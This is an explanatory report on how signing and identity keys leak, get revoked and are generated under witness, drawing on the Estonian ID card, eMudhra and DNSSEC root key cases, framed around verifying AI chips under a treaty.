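| Certificates cancelled | From 1 June 2018 |

Postimees suggests that Gemalto solved the problem after 2014. The official dates show that this was true only of newly issued cards, because until 2017 people were still renewing older cards with keys generated outside the chip.

The authorities knew of no misuse, but that is weak evidence that none occurred. Someone with a copy of a key could log in without the card or its PIN, and the login would look ordinary. Ansper doubted that even a thorough investigation could establish whether anyone had stolen keys. The police could not prove that Gemalto's server had deleted its copies of the keys, so they cancelled the certificates.

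ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* reports that the police sued Gemalto in September 2018 for a contractual penalty of €152 million. Gemalto said it had conducted settlement talks in good faith and was surprised that the police had broken them off.

Security auditors missed the practice for five years, according to an article by Airika Harrik on Parsovs's doctoral thesis. Margus Arm of Estonia's Information System Authority replied that an audit checks whether a process meets its requirements, and cannot find the fault if the requirements are wrong. That explanation does not fit this case well, because the contract contained the correct requirement and the auditors did not discover that the machines were doing something else.

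The police also had the machines in their offices. Their staff could watch a customer insert a card and see the machine report success without knowing where the key had come from. A Verifier's inspectors in a chip factory could be just as unable to tell where a key came from. Parsovs argued for a card that would be secure even if its manufacturer were malicious, perhaps by dividing each key so that no single party has all of it, but said that this needed much more research.

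### How public certificates revealed the faults

Estonia keeps the certificates of its identity cards in a public repository, so anyone can examine the public keys. Parsovs found cards with identical public keys, and therefore identical private keys. Two chips with working random number generators would almost never generate the same key, so these keys were probably generated outside the chips.

Parsovs reported the finding to the Information System Authority in February 2017. According to Postimees, officials took nearly 18 months to verify it. Cybernetica then used statistics to find the other cards with keys generated outside the chip. Almost all of these cards had a public key that no other card shared.

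As a toy example, suppose a card makes its RSA number by multiplying two different two-digit primes, chosen so that the result has four digits, with every such pair equally likely. A server uses only primes above 70, so its smallest result is 71 × 73 = 5,183. About 15% of the card's results are that large. The number 6,059, which is 73 × 83, could therefore have come from either machine. But the chance that ten cards in a row would all generate numbers of 5,183 or more is less than 1 in 100 million. This comparison doesn't require a private key.

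*Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Švenda, 2025) describes a collection of more than 60 million new RSA key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 types of smart card. Small differences in how each library or card generates its primes are enough to link a public key to a particular library. Ansper called the chance that the Estonian cards had generated the suspect keys themselves "microscopic".

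Some certificates in the repository also contained corrupted RSA moduli. A proper RSA modulus is the product of two very large primes, but a corrupted one may have small factors, which can make it much easier to factor. Parsovs reports that in one case the error led to the full recovery of the private key.

Keys generated on the chip, as Gemalto's should have been, can also be insecure. In 2017 Czech researchers found that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, including those in newer Estonian cards, chose their primes from a restricted set, which let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one. By Švenda's figures, this would take 140 years of processor time for a 2,048-bit RSA key from an affected chip, or less than two months on a thousand processors, compared with about 6 quadrillion years for a random 2,048-bit RSA number.

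These methods would be less useful for AI chips. A search for identical public keys works for any type of key, provided the searcher can see the certificates of all the chips. But the statistical test depends on the primes in RSA keys, and Caliptra uses elliptic-curve keys, which come from a random number instead. If a factory server chose that number well, the public key would look just like one generated on a chip, so nobody could repeat Cybernetica's discovery by studying the certificates.

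Public cases are probably only part of the total. Švenda lists known flaws in smart cards and security chips since 1996 and finds that academics and independent laboratories reported most of them, while manufacturers rarely did. In 2012, Estonian authorities found a flaw that affected the chips of all identity cards issued in 2011. They kept the details secret, and Harrik reports that this was still the case in 2021.

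Outsiders' access has improved little since then. When Švenda examined a later Estonian card in 2025, the design files and source code were unavailable, and sample chips were available only under an agreement that prevented publication of the results. The certificates had been so useful partly because Parsovs could read them without Gemalto's permission.

### Keys taken from chips and in transit

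An eSIM is a chip built into a phone or other device that does the job of a removable SIM card. It downloads a mobile operator's profile, which contains the secrets that identify a subscriber. In July 2025 Security Explorations, a Polish research company, reported that it had obtained the private key and certificate of an eSIM chip running software from Kigen, a major supplier. Security Explorations used them to download profiles from several operators in readable form.

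The operators' servers sent profiles to any chip with a valid certificate from the industry's CA, so one compromised chip exposed the secrets of operators that had no connection with it. Kigen issued a fix after tracing the flaw to an industry test profile that, like the sample keys in PCs, had remained usable in finished products.

Also in 2025, academic researchers showed that physical access to a server can expose the attestation keys of current server processors.

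States have tried to steal keys before they reach the customer. In February 2015 the news site The Intercept published documents from the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden describing how the US National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ had taken SIM keys from Gemalto, which also made Estonia's cards. A SIM card and its operator share a secret key, so Gemalto had to send the operator a copy of each card's key. The agencies searched the communications of people at SIM makers and operators for files of these keys. An agency that had a SIM's key could record its calls over the air and decrypt them without asking the operator or leaving a trace on its network.

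After investigating, Gemalto said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the agencies' operation took place in 2010 and 2011. It denied that the intruders could have stolen SIM keys on a massive scale, saying they had reached only its office networks and it already used a secure transfer system with most customers. The extent of the theft remains disputed.

The agencies could obtain the keys without attacking any SIM cards because the keys also existed as files. Google's batch keys and the keys in Estonia's renewed cards were exposed in the same way, because each private key had to be transferred from the computer that generated it to the device.

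## Replacing and revoking keys after a leak

When a firmware-signing key leaks, every chip that holds the key's hash has to stop accepting it. If the leaked key is a device identity key, the change has to reach every remote party that checks attestations. Remote parties are usually easier to update, because they run ordinary software that can download a new revocation list, while a chip may have only a few blank fuses left to change.

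### Changing what a chip accepts

Some chips have spare fuse slots for replacement keys. Suppose Example Chips burned the hashes of four firmware-signing keys into each accelerator, and the private half of key 1 leaks. The company signs new firmware with key 2, the owner installs it, and the chip then burns a bit that disables key 1. If the chip disabled key 1 before the new firmware was installed, it would reject the old firmware still in its flash memory and fail to start.

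Four key slots allow three replacements, and Caliptra's sixteen allow fifteen, as long as the spare private keys did not leak too. A company that keeps all its private keys on one server could leak them all at once, as Clevo leaked both of its Boot Guard keys in one update package. Disabling a leaked key also requires the chip's owner to install an update. A Prover who wanted to use the leaked key would not install it, so a Verifier would need reliable evidence of which keys each chip has disabled.

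A version counter blocks genuine firmware that turns out to have a flaw. If a chip has eight fuses for the counter and three are burned, the counter reads 00000111 and the chip rejects any firmware numbered below 3. To retire version 3, the maker releases version 4, and the chip burns another fuse once the new version works. The owner then cannot return to version 3, even if version 4 also has a fault, and the counter is full once all eight fuses are burned. Like the version check in Boot Guard, the counter does not protect against a leaked signing key.

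UEFI Secure Boot's list of forbidden software, known as dbx, is stored in rewritable memory, so it can grow after a computer ships. An entry can be the hash of one program or a whole certificate. A hash blocks only that program, so a thief with a signing key can always sign another program with a different hash. Listing the key's certificate blocks everything the thief might sign, along with every legitimate program signed with that key.

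The list also has to reach each computer. Matrosov and Pagani report that Microsoft published an update in July 2024 to block programs with a known Secure Boot bypass, but the UEFI Forum, the industry group whose list other suppliers relied on, did not include it. For about six months, computers that got the list from those suppliers kept accepting programs that Microsoft had publicly marked as unsafe.

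### Boot loaders that stayed trusted for eleven years

Software can stay trusted for much longer if nobody adds it to a revocation list. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identifies eleven old shims that attackers could use to bypass Secure Boot. Shims are small boot loaders that Microsoft signs so that Linux and some diagnostic tools can start on PCs that trust Microsoft's keys. No key had leaked, but these shims had flaws that developers had fixed years earlier, and the signatures on the old versions were still valid.

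Harper (2026) explains in *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years* that one of these old shims would run on any PC with Microsoft's certificate for third-party boot software. An attacker therefore did not need to find a computer that already used one. The shim could then start malware before the operating system loaded.

SC Media's *Old Microsoft-signed UEFI applications can bypass Secure Boot* (2026) reports that the Microsoft certificate behind the signatures had expired, but nobody had explicitly revoked the shims. Expiry made no difference, as with the sample keys in PKfail. Enforcing expiry dates would be awkward because a working computer might fail to start once a certificate expired. SC Media also reports CERT/CC's explanation that companies had not updated their own boot loaders to fix known flaws.

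ESET reported the problem in February 2026, and Microsoft added the eleven shims to dbx on 9 June. Harper counts eleven years of exposure, while TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) dates the problem to 2013. Fully updated Windows 11 computers now reject the shims. A PC without the updated dbx still accepts them and otherwise works normally.

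A list of hashes blocks only the programs on it, so an old shim can be left off by mistake. A minimum version number shared by all shims would have blocked the old versions as a group.

### Changing what remote parties accept

A certificate revocation list is a file of revoked certificates' serial numbers that a CA signs and regularly republishes. Software checking a certificate can download the issuer's latest list and reject the certificate if its number is there. In an online status check, the software instead asks a server about one certificate and receives a signed answer. That answer can be more recent than a downloaded list, but the server's operator learns which certificates people are checking.

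Both methods depend on what the software does when it gets no answer. If it accepts the certificate anyway, an attacker who controls the network only has to block the connection. If it rejects the certificate, every genuine device fails the check whenever the server is down. A Verifier would have to reject the certificate, so it would need a procedure for outages that did not assume the Prover was cheating.

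A CA normally signs the revocation list for the certificates it has issued, so a thief with the CA's key could publish an empty list. The CA one level up therefore has to revoke the compromised CA's certificate. A root has no CA above it, so removing one requires changing the software of everyone who trusts it.

Revoking a leaked key stops the thief from using it but leaves the genuine device without a usable identity. If a firmware bug exposed the key but not the fused secret, corrected firmware can give the chip a new key, which the chip or its CA then certifies. This repair fails if the thief also has the secret that proves a certification request comes from the real chip, because the thief can then send the same request.

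### The eMudhra compromise

A CA compromise in October 2026 tested these methods on the public web. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) describes eMudhra as one of the few Indian root CAs that the major browsers trusted. On 30 April 2025, the company had created eight intermediate CAs in a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed procedure for generating important keys. Six were for websites and two were for signing software.

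Each of the eight private keys should have been a random 384-bit number. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, found that all of them were below 256 and that one was 4. Helme's laptop recovered the keys in less than a second from the public certificates, which had passed every normal format check.

eMudhra (2026) states that it generated the keys in certified HSMs, but that a step for exporting and importing encrypted keys produced a second, weak set beside the strong one. The company then published certificates for the weak set. Its leadership later blamed an error in a script and promised a full analysis of the cause. The error survived two rounds of independent audits.

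A warning had come within weeks. In June 2025 an outsider noticed that the signatures on several of eMudhra's revocation lists were invalid and asked whether the company had used the wrong private key. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), a public incident record, shows that the outsider had no reply after 48 hours. According to a second Mozilla Bugzilla record (2025), eMudhra later explained that it had signed the lists for six intermediate CAs with an incorrect key configuration. A mix-up between strong and weak keys would produce this fault, but eMudhra has not confirmed the connection. Mozilla's *Private key compromise of eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (2026) links the two incidents.

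Browser vendors reacted quickly once they learned of the compromise. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received a report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October 2026 and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59. Firefox downloads Mozilla's block list without an update or a restart. According to Jackson's public status page, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), Chrome blocked the certificates on the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

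eMudhra itself revoked the eight certificates on 18 October, but this did nothing for much of the world's software. Helme points out that curl, Git, Python, Java and most other programs outside browsers trust a list of roots on disk and do not check revocation by default. Mozilla therefore removed the eMudhra root from the list it supplies to other software. Even that was only a partial fix, because another company, Sectigo, had also certified the eight intermediates under its own root. On Apple computers that had the block, the built-in copy of curl still used a file of roots that Apple had not updated.

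Some devices may never receive the change. Helme names cameras, routers, cars, medical devices, payment terminals and industrial controllers, and describes their trust lists as frozen until 2039. In *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, Mangum (2026) thinks this is probably right for Linux devices but not for small microcontrollers. A microcontroller often talks only to its maker's servers and doesn't need a full set of web roots. Tom's Hardware warns in *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* that billions of older devices and installations may be vulnerable, but nobody has published a count.

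No one can establish whether attackers used the keys. Browsers require website certificates to appear in public logs, and the logs contain none from these CAs, so browser users were safe. But software that doesn't check the logs would have accepted a forged certificate that the attacker never logged. eMudhra knows of no misuse, but for nearly 18 months anyone could have calculated the keys without breaking into anything.

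The eight CAs had issued no certificates to customers, so revoking them alone would have disrupted nobody. Removing the root above them affected about 30,800 valid certificates, all belonging to one group of US institutions. eMudhra is leaving the website certificate business. Chrome and Firefox planned to phase out its other main root by rejecting only certificates issued after 16 November 2026, while Apple planned to reject all certificates under that root from 30 November. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* later reported that eight more CAs had lost their certificates and that Microsoft had withdrawn its trust.

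### How well earlier leaks could be repaired

The eMudhra certificates were in software, so most computers could at least receive a correction. The four earlier cases show that a fix depends heavily on where a device stores the data that has to change.

| Case | Where the key or its hash is stored | Available repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot Guard | Hash in fuses | None for a leaked key-manifest key | Affected computers accept the key for life |
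| PKfail | Platform Key in rewritable memory | Firmware update or replacement tool | Computers whose owners do not install it |
| Android batch keys | Private key in each phone of the batch | Google's revocation list | Services that ignore the list, and honest owners who fail the check |
| Keystone | Private key in write-once memory | Destruction of unsold wallets and a new key for future ones | Wallets already sold |

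### A compromised factory CA

Suppose one of Example Chips' facility CAs certified 10,000 accelerators a month for 20 months, or 200,000 in all, and the company then learns that somebody has copied the CA's private key. Revoking the CA's certificate stops the thief from passing off fake devices as genuine, but it also makes all 200,000 genuine chips fail attestation, even though they still work. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues used, those chips are worth $6 billion.

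The genuine chips still have their identity keys, so a new CA can certify the same public keys, but someone first has to confirm that each key belongs to a genuine chip. If an inspector needs ten minutes per chip, 50 inspectors working eight hours a day can check 2,400 chips a day.

Example Chips could skip the chips it certified before the theft if it knew when the theft took place and had given an outside body a list of its public keys each month, before the thief could add to it. It would need the list because the thief can write any date on a false certificate.

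| What the company knows about the theft | Chips on a reliable list | Chips to inspect | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happened at the end of month 15 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 21 |
| It happened at some point after month 8 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 50 |
| It could have happened at any time | 0 | 200,000 | 83 |

Not knowing when the key was stolen quadruples the work. It also means that any attestation since the earliest possible date of the theft might have come from a false device, so the Verifier would have to reconsider up to 20 months of reports.

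Example Chips could limit the damage by using each facility CA for only one month's production. A theft might then affect 10,000 chips, and inspectors could check them in about four days. This works only if the company destroys or locks away each old key, since a thief who found all 20 on one server could do as much damage as before.

### When revocation is enough

Baker and colleagues argue that revocation keeps stolen keys from creating permanent vulnerabilities. For device identity keys and the keys of intermediate CAs, this is right under certain conditions:

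- Somebody discovers the theft.
- The thief does not have the higher key that signs the revocation.
- Everyone who relies on the stolen key learns of the revocation, and rejects certificates when they cannot check.
- Genuine devices can get new keys or certificates.

Checking for revoked keys would be much easier under a treaty than on the web. eMudhra's certificates had to be blocked in many different programs, but a treaty might have a single Verifier with one list to update.

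Discovery is the hardest condition to meet. A state that had stolen a factory CA's key would probably use it sparingly and tell nobody. An outsider was able to discover the weak eMudhra keys by studying the public certificates, but this still took almost 18 months.

The argument does not apply to keys that a device cannot replace, such as those in the Boot Guard and Keystone cases. Baker and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that insecure AI chips may need to be replaced.

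A temporary vulnerability could also do lasting damage. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A Prover who exploited a stolen key for 18 months could finish several such projects, and revoking the key afterwards would not undo them.

### Who controls revocation

Whoever runs the revocation list can make another state's chips fail inspection. If an American manufacturer's CA certified the chips in a Chinese data centre, the US government could order the company to revoke their certificates during an unrelated dispute. The chips would keep computing, but China would appear to be violating the treaty. A legitimate revocation could have the same effect, and China might not be able to tell whether a given revocation was legitimate.

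On the web, a few American organisations already have this kind of power. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) told users of a Czech academic network to replace certificates because their supplier, HARICA, had broken its own certificate policy. The rules gave HARICA five days to revoke them. CESNET says that Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla mainly control the body that sets the rules. Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* records that Microsoft's own certificate authority has missed the same deadline, and a commenter there asked whether the company was choosing not to comply.

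Foreign companies decided whether an Indian CA's certificates would work in both 2014 and 2026, though both decisions had sound technical reasons. In 2014, Google found that a CA run by India's National Informatics Centre had issued unauthorised certificates for Google's websites, and Microsoft stopped trusting three Indian CA certificates. Wilson (2014) argued that government CAs could still be trusted if they followed the same rules as commercial ones.

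Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would prevent one state from disabling another's chips on its own, but a Prover with a veto could block the revocation of a key it had stolen. A treaty could let either side suspend a key immediately but require both to agree before declaring a violation. Chips that use the suspended key would then go to inspectors, and a false alarm would cause a delay instead of ending the agreement.

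### Replacing an algorithm

Breaking a signature algorithm is like leaking every private key that uses it. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures by calculating private keys from public ones. A spare fuse slot would then be useless if it held the hash of another key of the same type.

A 48-byte fused hash can represent a public key of any type or size, so it does not prevent a change of algorithm. The permanent start-up code makes the change difficult because it contains the routine for checking signatures. AMD worked around the faulty check in its processors with an update, but a chip that does not allow such an update will use its original algorithms for life.

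Post-quantum signatures, designed to withstand quantum computers, therefore must be built into the chip from the start. In October 2025 Matrosov and Pagani found only discussions and a few trial versions of them for PC firmware, and expected the change to take years because so many components need updating. Ivezic (2026), in *eMudhra CA Key Failure Is a Q-Day Rehearsal for Web PKI*, sees the same pattern in the eMudhra case, where browsers changed within hours but Linux systems and embedded devices could take years. Replacing an algorithm would be harder still, because eMudhra's customers could at least move to new certificates that their existing software understood.

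The replacement algorithms may also have weaknesses. The security of ML-DSA, which Caliptra uses alongside elliptic-curve signatures, depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST standardized ML-DSA in 2024 after several years of public review, but nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so someone may find a better attack.

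A chip designer still has to choose algorithms that will last as long as the hardware. One safeguard is to require two signatures on all firmware, each made with a different kind of algorithm. The second could use SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, which relies only on hash functions. Its signatures take up at least 7,856 bytes, and the chip needs more permanent code to check them. The chip must reject firmware unless both signatures are valid, because if it accepts either one alone, an attacker only has to break the weaker algorithm.

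## How signing keys are generated and used under witness

eMudhra created its eight weak keys in a scripted ceremony, using certified HSMs, so holding a ceremony does not guarantee a sound key. The ceremonies for the internet's root key are far better documented, and they show how much witnesses can establish when the operator publishes nearly everything.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Servers called resolvers look up these names for users. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let resolvers detect false answers. The signatures form chains that end in one key pair for the root of the system, and resolvers around the world store the public key.

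Two organisations hold the signing keys for the DNS root. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, holds a key-signing key that signs only other keys. The American company Verisign holds the zone-signing key, which signs everything else. Verisign uses its key regularly, while ICANN needs its key only about four times a year and can keep it in a safe the rest of the time.

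ICANN's IANA department runs two sites for the key, one in Virginia and one in California. The table combines the access rules in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) with the quorums in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025).

| Barrier | What it takes to open it |
|---|---|
| Ceremony room and safe room | Two authorised staff members together |
| Safe with the HSMs | A combination known to two staff members |
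| Safe with the officers' credentials | A combination known to two other staff members |
| Each officer's deposit box in that safe | The officer's key and the ceremony administrator's key |
| HSM | Credentials of 3 of the site's 7 officers |
| Encrypted backup, if every HSM is lost | 5 of 7 recovery shares |

The officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community with no ties to ICANN or Verisign, and nobody may serve at both sites. Under these rules, activating an HSM takes at least seven people: three officers, two staff members who open the safes, the administrator and an internal witness.

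The policy sets the PIN on every officer's smartcard to 11223344. Foley (2024), in *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes*, told participants that IANA would do without a PIN if it could, because it relies on physical security to protect the cards. Someone who removed three cards from their boxes could use them, so the outside officers add little protection if the staff can defeat the safes and alarms.

### A ceremony from start to finish

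IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists a minimum of 13 people for a key ceremony, including an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign. Members of the public and journalists can apply to attend. The administrator performs the steps in the script, and the internal witness records every departure from it.

IANA generated the current root key, KSK-2024, in Culpeper, Virginia, on 26 April 2024. The script for such a ceremony has to include these steps:

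1. The officers activate an HSM, which generates the key pair.
2. The administrator announces the hash of the new key to the witnesses.
3. The HSM exports the public key and encrypted backups of the private key, two for each site.
4. Staff load the key into the other HSMs at the site, then seal the backups for the other site in tamper-evident bags.

Couriers carry the sealed bags to the second site. If anyone loses track of a bag on the way, IANA has to treat the key as compromised and never use it.

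IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* provides downloads of that day's annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing computer's log, and the computer's complete operating system with a hash.

An ordinary quarterly ceremony uses the existing key. Verisign sends a file with its public keys for the next quarter. If the software can't trace the file to Verisign's previous request, a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out the file's hash, in person or over a loudspeaker. The HSM then signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter, and each signature is valid for 21 days. Anyone who stole the signed file would get only signatures that Verisign already planned to publish.

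IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that during the pandemic, in April 2020 and again in February 2021, staff signed nine months' worth of keys in a single session. ICANN describes attendance in that period as remote-only. To make up the quorum, officers who could not travel had to let staff use their credentials while the officers watched by video.

### The key change of October 2026

ICANN has replaced the root key twice, on 11 October 2018 and on 11 October 2026. The pandemic delayed the second replacement, and then the HSM model in use reached the end of its life. ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) set out the plan to discard a replacement key generated in April 2023 and make another in new HSMs.

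Resolvers that update their own list of trusted keys accept a new root key only after seeing it for 30 days. ICANN added KSK-2024 to the root zone in January 2025, 21 months before using it to sign. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report which root keys they trust had adopted it.

JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the change to the new key went as planned, although ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found two reports of problems in user forums. An administrator said mail had stopped on servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, and the owner of an ASUS router said its firmware contained only the old key.

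ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and plans to delete its private half in April. Even with years of notice and no emergency, a few devices failed because their makers had not updated a stored public key.

### Splitting a secret among several people

Decrypting IANA's backups requires a key that no single person can use. An HSM generates that key and splits it into seven shares, any five of which can restore it. The standard method for splitting a key, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola.

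Suppose Example Chips wants to split the secret 7 among five people so that any three can recover it. It picks two random numbers, 3 and 5, and calculates each person's share from their position x, keeping the remainder after division by 17:

share = 7 + 3x + 5x² mod 17

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 11 |

The secret is the value at x = 0. Any three holders can calculate it by multiplying their shares by fixed numbers that depend only on their positions. For holders 1, 2 and 3, and then for holders 2, 3 and 4, the sums are:

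(3 × 15) − (3 × 16) + 10 = 7

(6 × 16) − (8 × 10) + (3 × 14) = 58, and 58 mod 17 = 7

Holders 1 and 2 alone can work out only that the secret is 3 less than holder 3's share. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, so all 17 possible secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power the two holders have.

Choosing a quorum involves a compromise between the risks of theft and loss. In a 3-of-5 scheme, three dishonest holders can take the secret, and losing three shares destroys it. Encryption Consulting, a firm that advises companies on their CAs, describes 3-of-5 and 3-of-7 as common for company root keys and recommends that the people in a quorum not all report to the same manager. IANA requires its seven shareholders to prove once a year that they still have their shares. This check detects a lost card but may miss one with the wrong number on it.

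### Signing without assembling the key

Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but the holders have to reassemble the key to use it. The officers' quorum for the root HSMs has a similar limit, because the HSM contains the whole private key and only its own programming enforces the three-officer requirement.

In threshold signing, several machines each hold a share of the key and produce part of the signature, and no machine ever holds the whole key. Example Chips' toy RSA key from the first section was 7, and its signature on the hash 6 was 30. Suppose three machines hold the numbers 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 7. Each raises the hash to the power of its own share:

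6² mod 33 = 3

6⁴ mod 33 = 9

6¹ mod 33 = 6

Multiplying the results gives 3 × 9 × 6 = 162, and 162 mod 33 = 30. This is the ordinary signature, so a chip can check it with the ordinary public key and needs no new hardware. Real shares are large random numbers. Combining this with Shamir's method lets any three of five machines sign.

The machines can also change their shares without changing the key. If they switch from 2, 4 and 1 to 3, 1 and 3, the total is still 7, but a share stolen before the switch can't be combined with shares stolen after it. To recover the key, a thief has to break into enough machines between two changes.

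Somebody still had to know the number 7 to divide it. Distributed key generation avoids that step, and it is easiest with keys of the elliptic-curve type. In a toy version, a private key is a number and the public key is 5 raised to that power, with the remainder after division by 23. Three machines each choose a secret number and publish the result:

| Machine | Secret number | Published value |
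|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

The joint public key is 10 × 8 × 4 mod 23 = 21. The matching private key is 3 + 6 + 4 = 13, since 5¹³ mod 23 is also 21, but no machine has calculated that sum.

A machine can cheat by publishing its value last. If C waits for the other two values and publishes 12, the joint public key becomes 10 × 8 × 12 mod 23 = 17. C chose 12 to get this result because 5⁷ mod 23 is 17, so C alone holds the entire private key, 7. To prevent this, every machine first publishes a hash of its value, which commits it to that value before it sees the others, and then proves that it knows the secret number that produced it.

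These methods work well for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures because parts of the calculation can be added or multiplied. Hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA lack this structure, so splitting them takes much more computation. The protection also depends on the machines being independent, because if all five come from one manufacturer, a single hidden flaw could expose every share.

### What witnesses can establish

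Witnesses and cameras can establish who was in the room and which steps they took. Under Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018), which was used for DNSSEC keys other than the root key, participants record the time of each step and put the equipment where everyone can see it. In an earlier Packet Clearing House script, someone reads out the software's checksum so that witnesses can compare it. Anyone can download the operating system that IANA used for the root key and examine it years later.

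A good ceremony also lets witnesses verify which public key it produced. At ICANN's ceremony, witnesses hear the hash of the root key immediately after the HSM generates it and can compare it with the key that ICANN later publishes. If eMudhra's weak keys replaced strong ones after generation, as the company says, comparing the certificates with hashes announced in the room would probably have exposed the mistake that day.

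None of this shows what happens inside the HSM. A rigged HSM could produce a key that its manufacturer had chosen years earlier, and the hash would look just as random to everyone in the room. IANA compares each HSM's serial number and sealed bag with its records from the acceptance test, which is good evidence that nobody swapped the device after that test but doesn't show what the factory put in it. The published operating system doesn't help either, because it runs on the laptop that sends commands to the HSM.

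Witnesses also cannot show that no other copy of the key exists. They can confirm only that the script called for two backups per site and that they saw those backups sealed. After the ceremony, assurance about the key depends on seals, alarms and the records of the next session.

### Hidden channels in random values

A dishonest HSM might also leak the key through its signatures. Many signature schemes, including the elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA, need a new random number for each signature, and the device chooses that number. It could try one random number after another until the last eight bits of the signature matched eight bits of the private key, which would take 256 attempts on average. Thirty-two signatures made this way would reveal a 256-bit key to anyone who knew to read those bits. If the device encrypted the bits first, the signatures would look normal to anyone without the decryption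 key.

Mistakes with random numbers can also expose a key. In 2010 the hacker group fail0verflow showed that Sony had used the same number in every signature on PlayStation 3 software, which let outsiders calculate the private signing key.

The root key's signatures have so far avoided this danger because the form of RSA it uses involves no random number and allows only one valid signature for a given key and message. That will change if ICANN follows its plan, reported by Domain Brief, to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire RSA in 2029. ECDSA needs a new secret number for each signature. A device can derive that number from the key and the message instead of generating it randomly, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the private key.

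The channel narrows when other parties contribute to the secret number. In the toy system with powers of 5, suppose the HSM chooses the secret number 3 and commits to it by publishing 5³ mod 23 = 10. A witness then supplies 6, and the HSM has to use 3 + 6 = 9. Anyone can check this without learning the HSM's number, because the value in the signature must be 10 × 5⁶ mod 23 = 11. The HSM chose 3 before it knew the witness's number, so it cannot steer the result. The same procedure works when a device generates a key.

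One narrow channel remains because the HSM can see each result before returning it and could report a false failure to withhold certain results. If half the attempts failed, the pattern would be obvious, but one failure a month might pass for an ordinary fault. The operator therefore has to record failed attempts as carefully as successful ones.

### Audits and certificates

Most buyers of certificates and chips never attend a ceremony and rely on auditors and testing laboratories. The table summarises the main kinds of inspection.

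| Inspection | What the inspectors examine | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the DNSSEC root operators | Whether the operator follows its own published procedures | Every year |
| Audit of a commercial web CA | Compliance with the browsers' rules, partly by sampling | At least every year |
| FIPS 140 validation of an HSM | One hardware model with a given firmware version | Once per version; certificates normally last five years |
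| Common Criteria visit to a chip factory | Access control, networks, handling of secrets and scrap | About every two years |

The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, sets the rules for web CAs. For a root key, a CA must write a script, have an independent auditor watch the ceremony or a recording of it, and obtain the auditor's report. When eMudhra created its intermediate keys in 2025, the rules only recommended an auditor or a recording for intermediates that a CA runs itself, even though browsers rely on these keys every day.

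An audit opinion also covers a past period. In the report published by Verisign (2026), the auditor found that the company's controls for root-zone signing were effective throughout 2025. The auditor signed the report on 6 March 2026 and warned that controls may become inadequate as conditions change.

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for devices that handle keys. Accredited laboratories test the devices, and the US and Canadian governments issue the certificates. At level 3, the device must resist tampering and erase its keys if someone opens certain parts of it. At level 4, a protective envelope must detect attempts to break in from any direction. IANA's older HSMs met level 4 of the previous version of the standard, and its policy now also accepts level 3 of the current version, even for a model still under review.

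The laboratory tests samples that the manufacturer provides, so the certificate is weak evidence that a particular unit wasn't altered on its way to the customer. The evaluation can also miss a design flaw. The Infineon chips that generated weak RSA keys for Estonia's newer identity cards had passed both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria evaluations.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, includes visits to the sites where smart-card chips are designed and made. The mobile industry runs a similar scheme for factories that write keys into SIM cards. Inspectors under both schemes check things that a product test doesn't cover, such as who can enter the key-server room and what happens to rejected chips. But their visits are scheduled and last only a few days, and the factory reports on itself between them.

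### The key stolen from Microsoft

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read the email of US government officials. It had obtained one of the private keys Microsoft uses to sign login tokens, which show a mail server that a user has already logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use it to open business and government mailboxes as well. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* reports that the intrusion affected 503 accounts in more than 20 organisations.

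The key dated from 2016. Microsoft had intended to retire it in 2021, but its servers still accepted it in 2023. By contrast, IANA's policy requires staff to destroy a replaced root key at each site's next ceremony after 30 days have passed.

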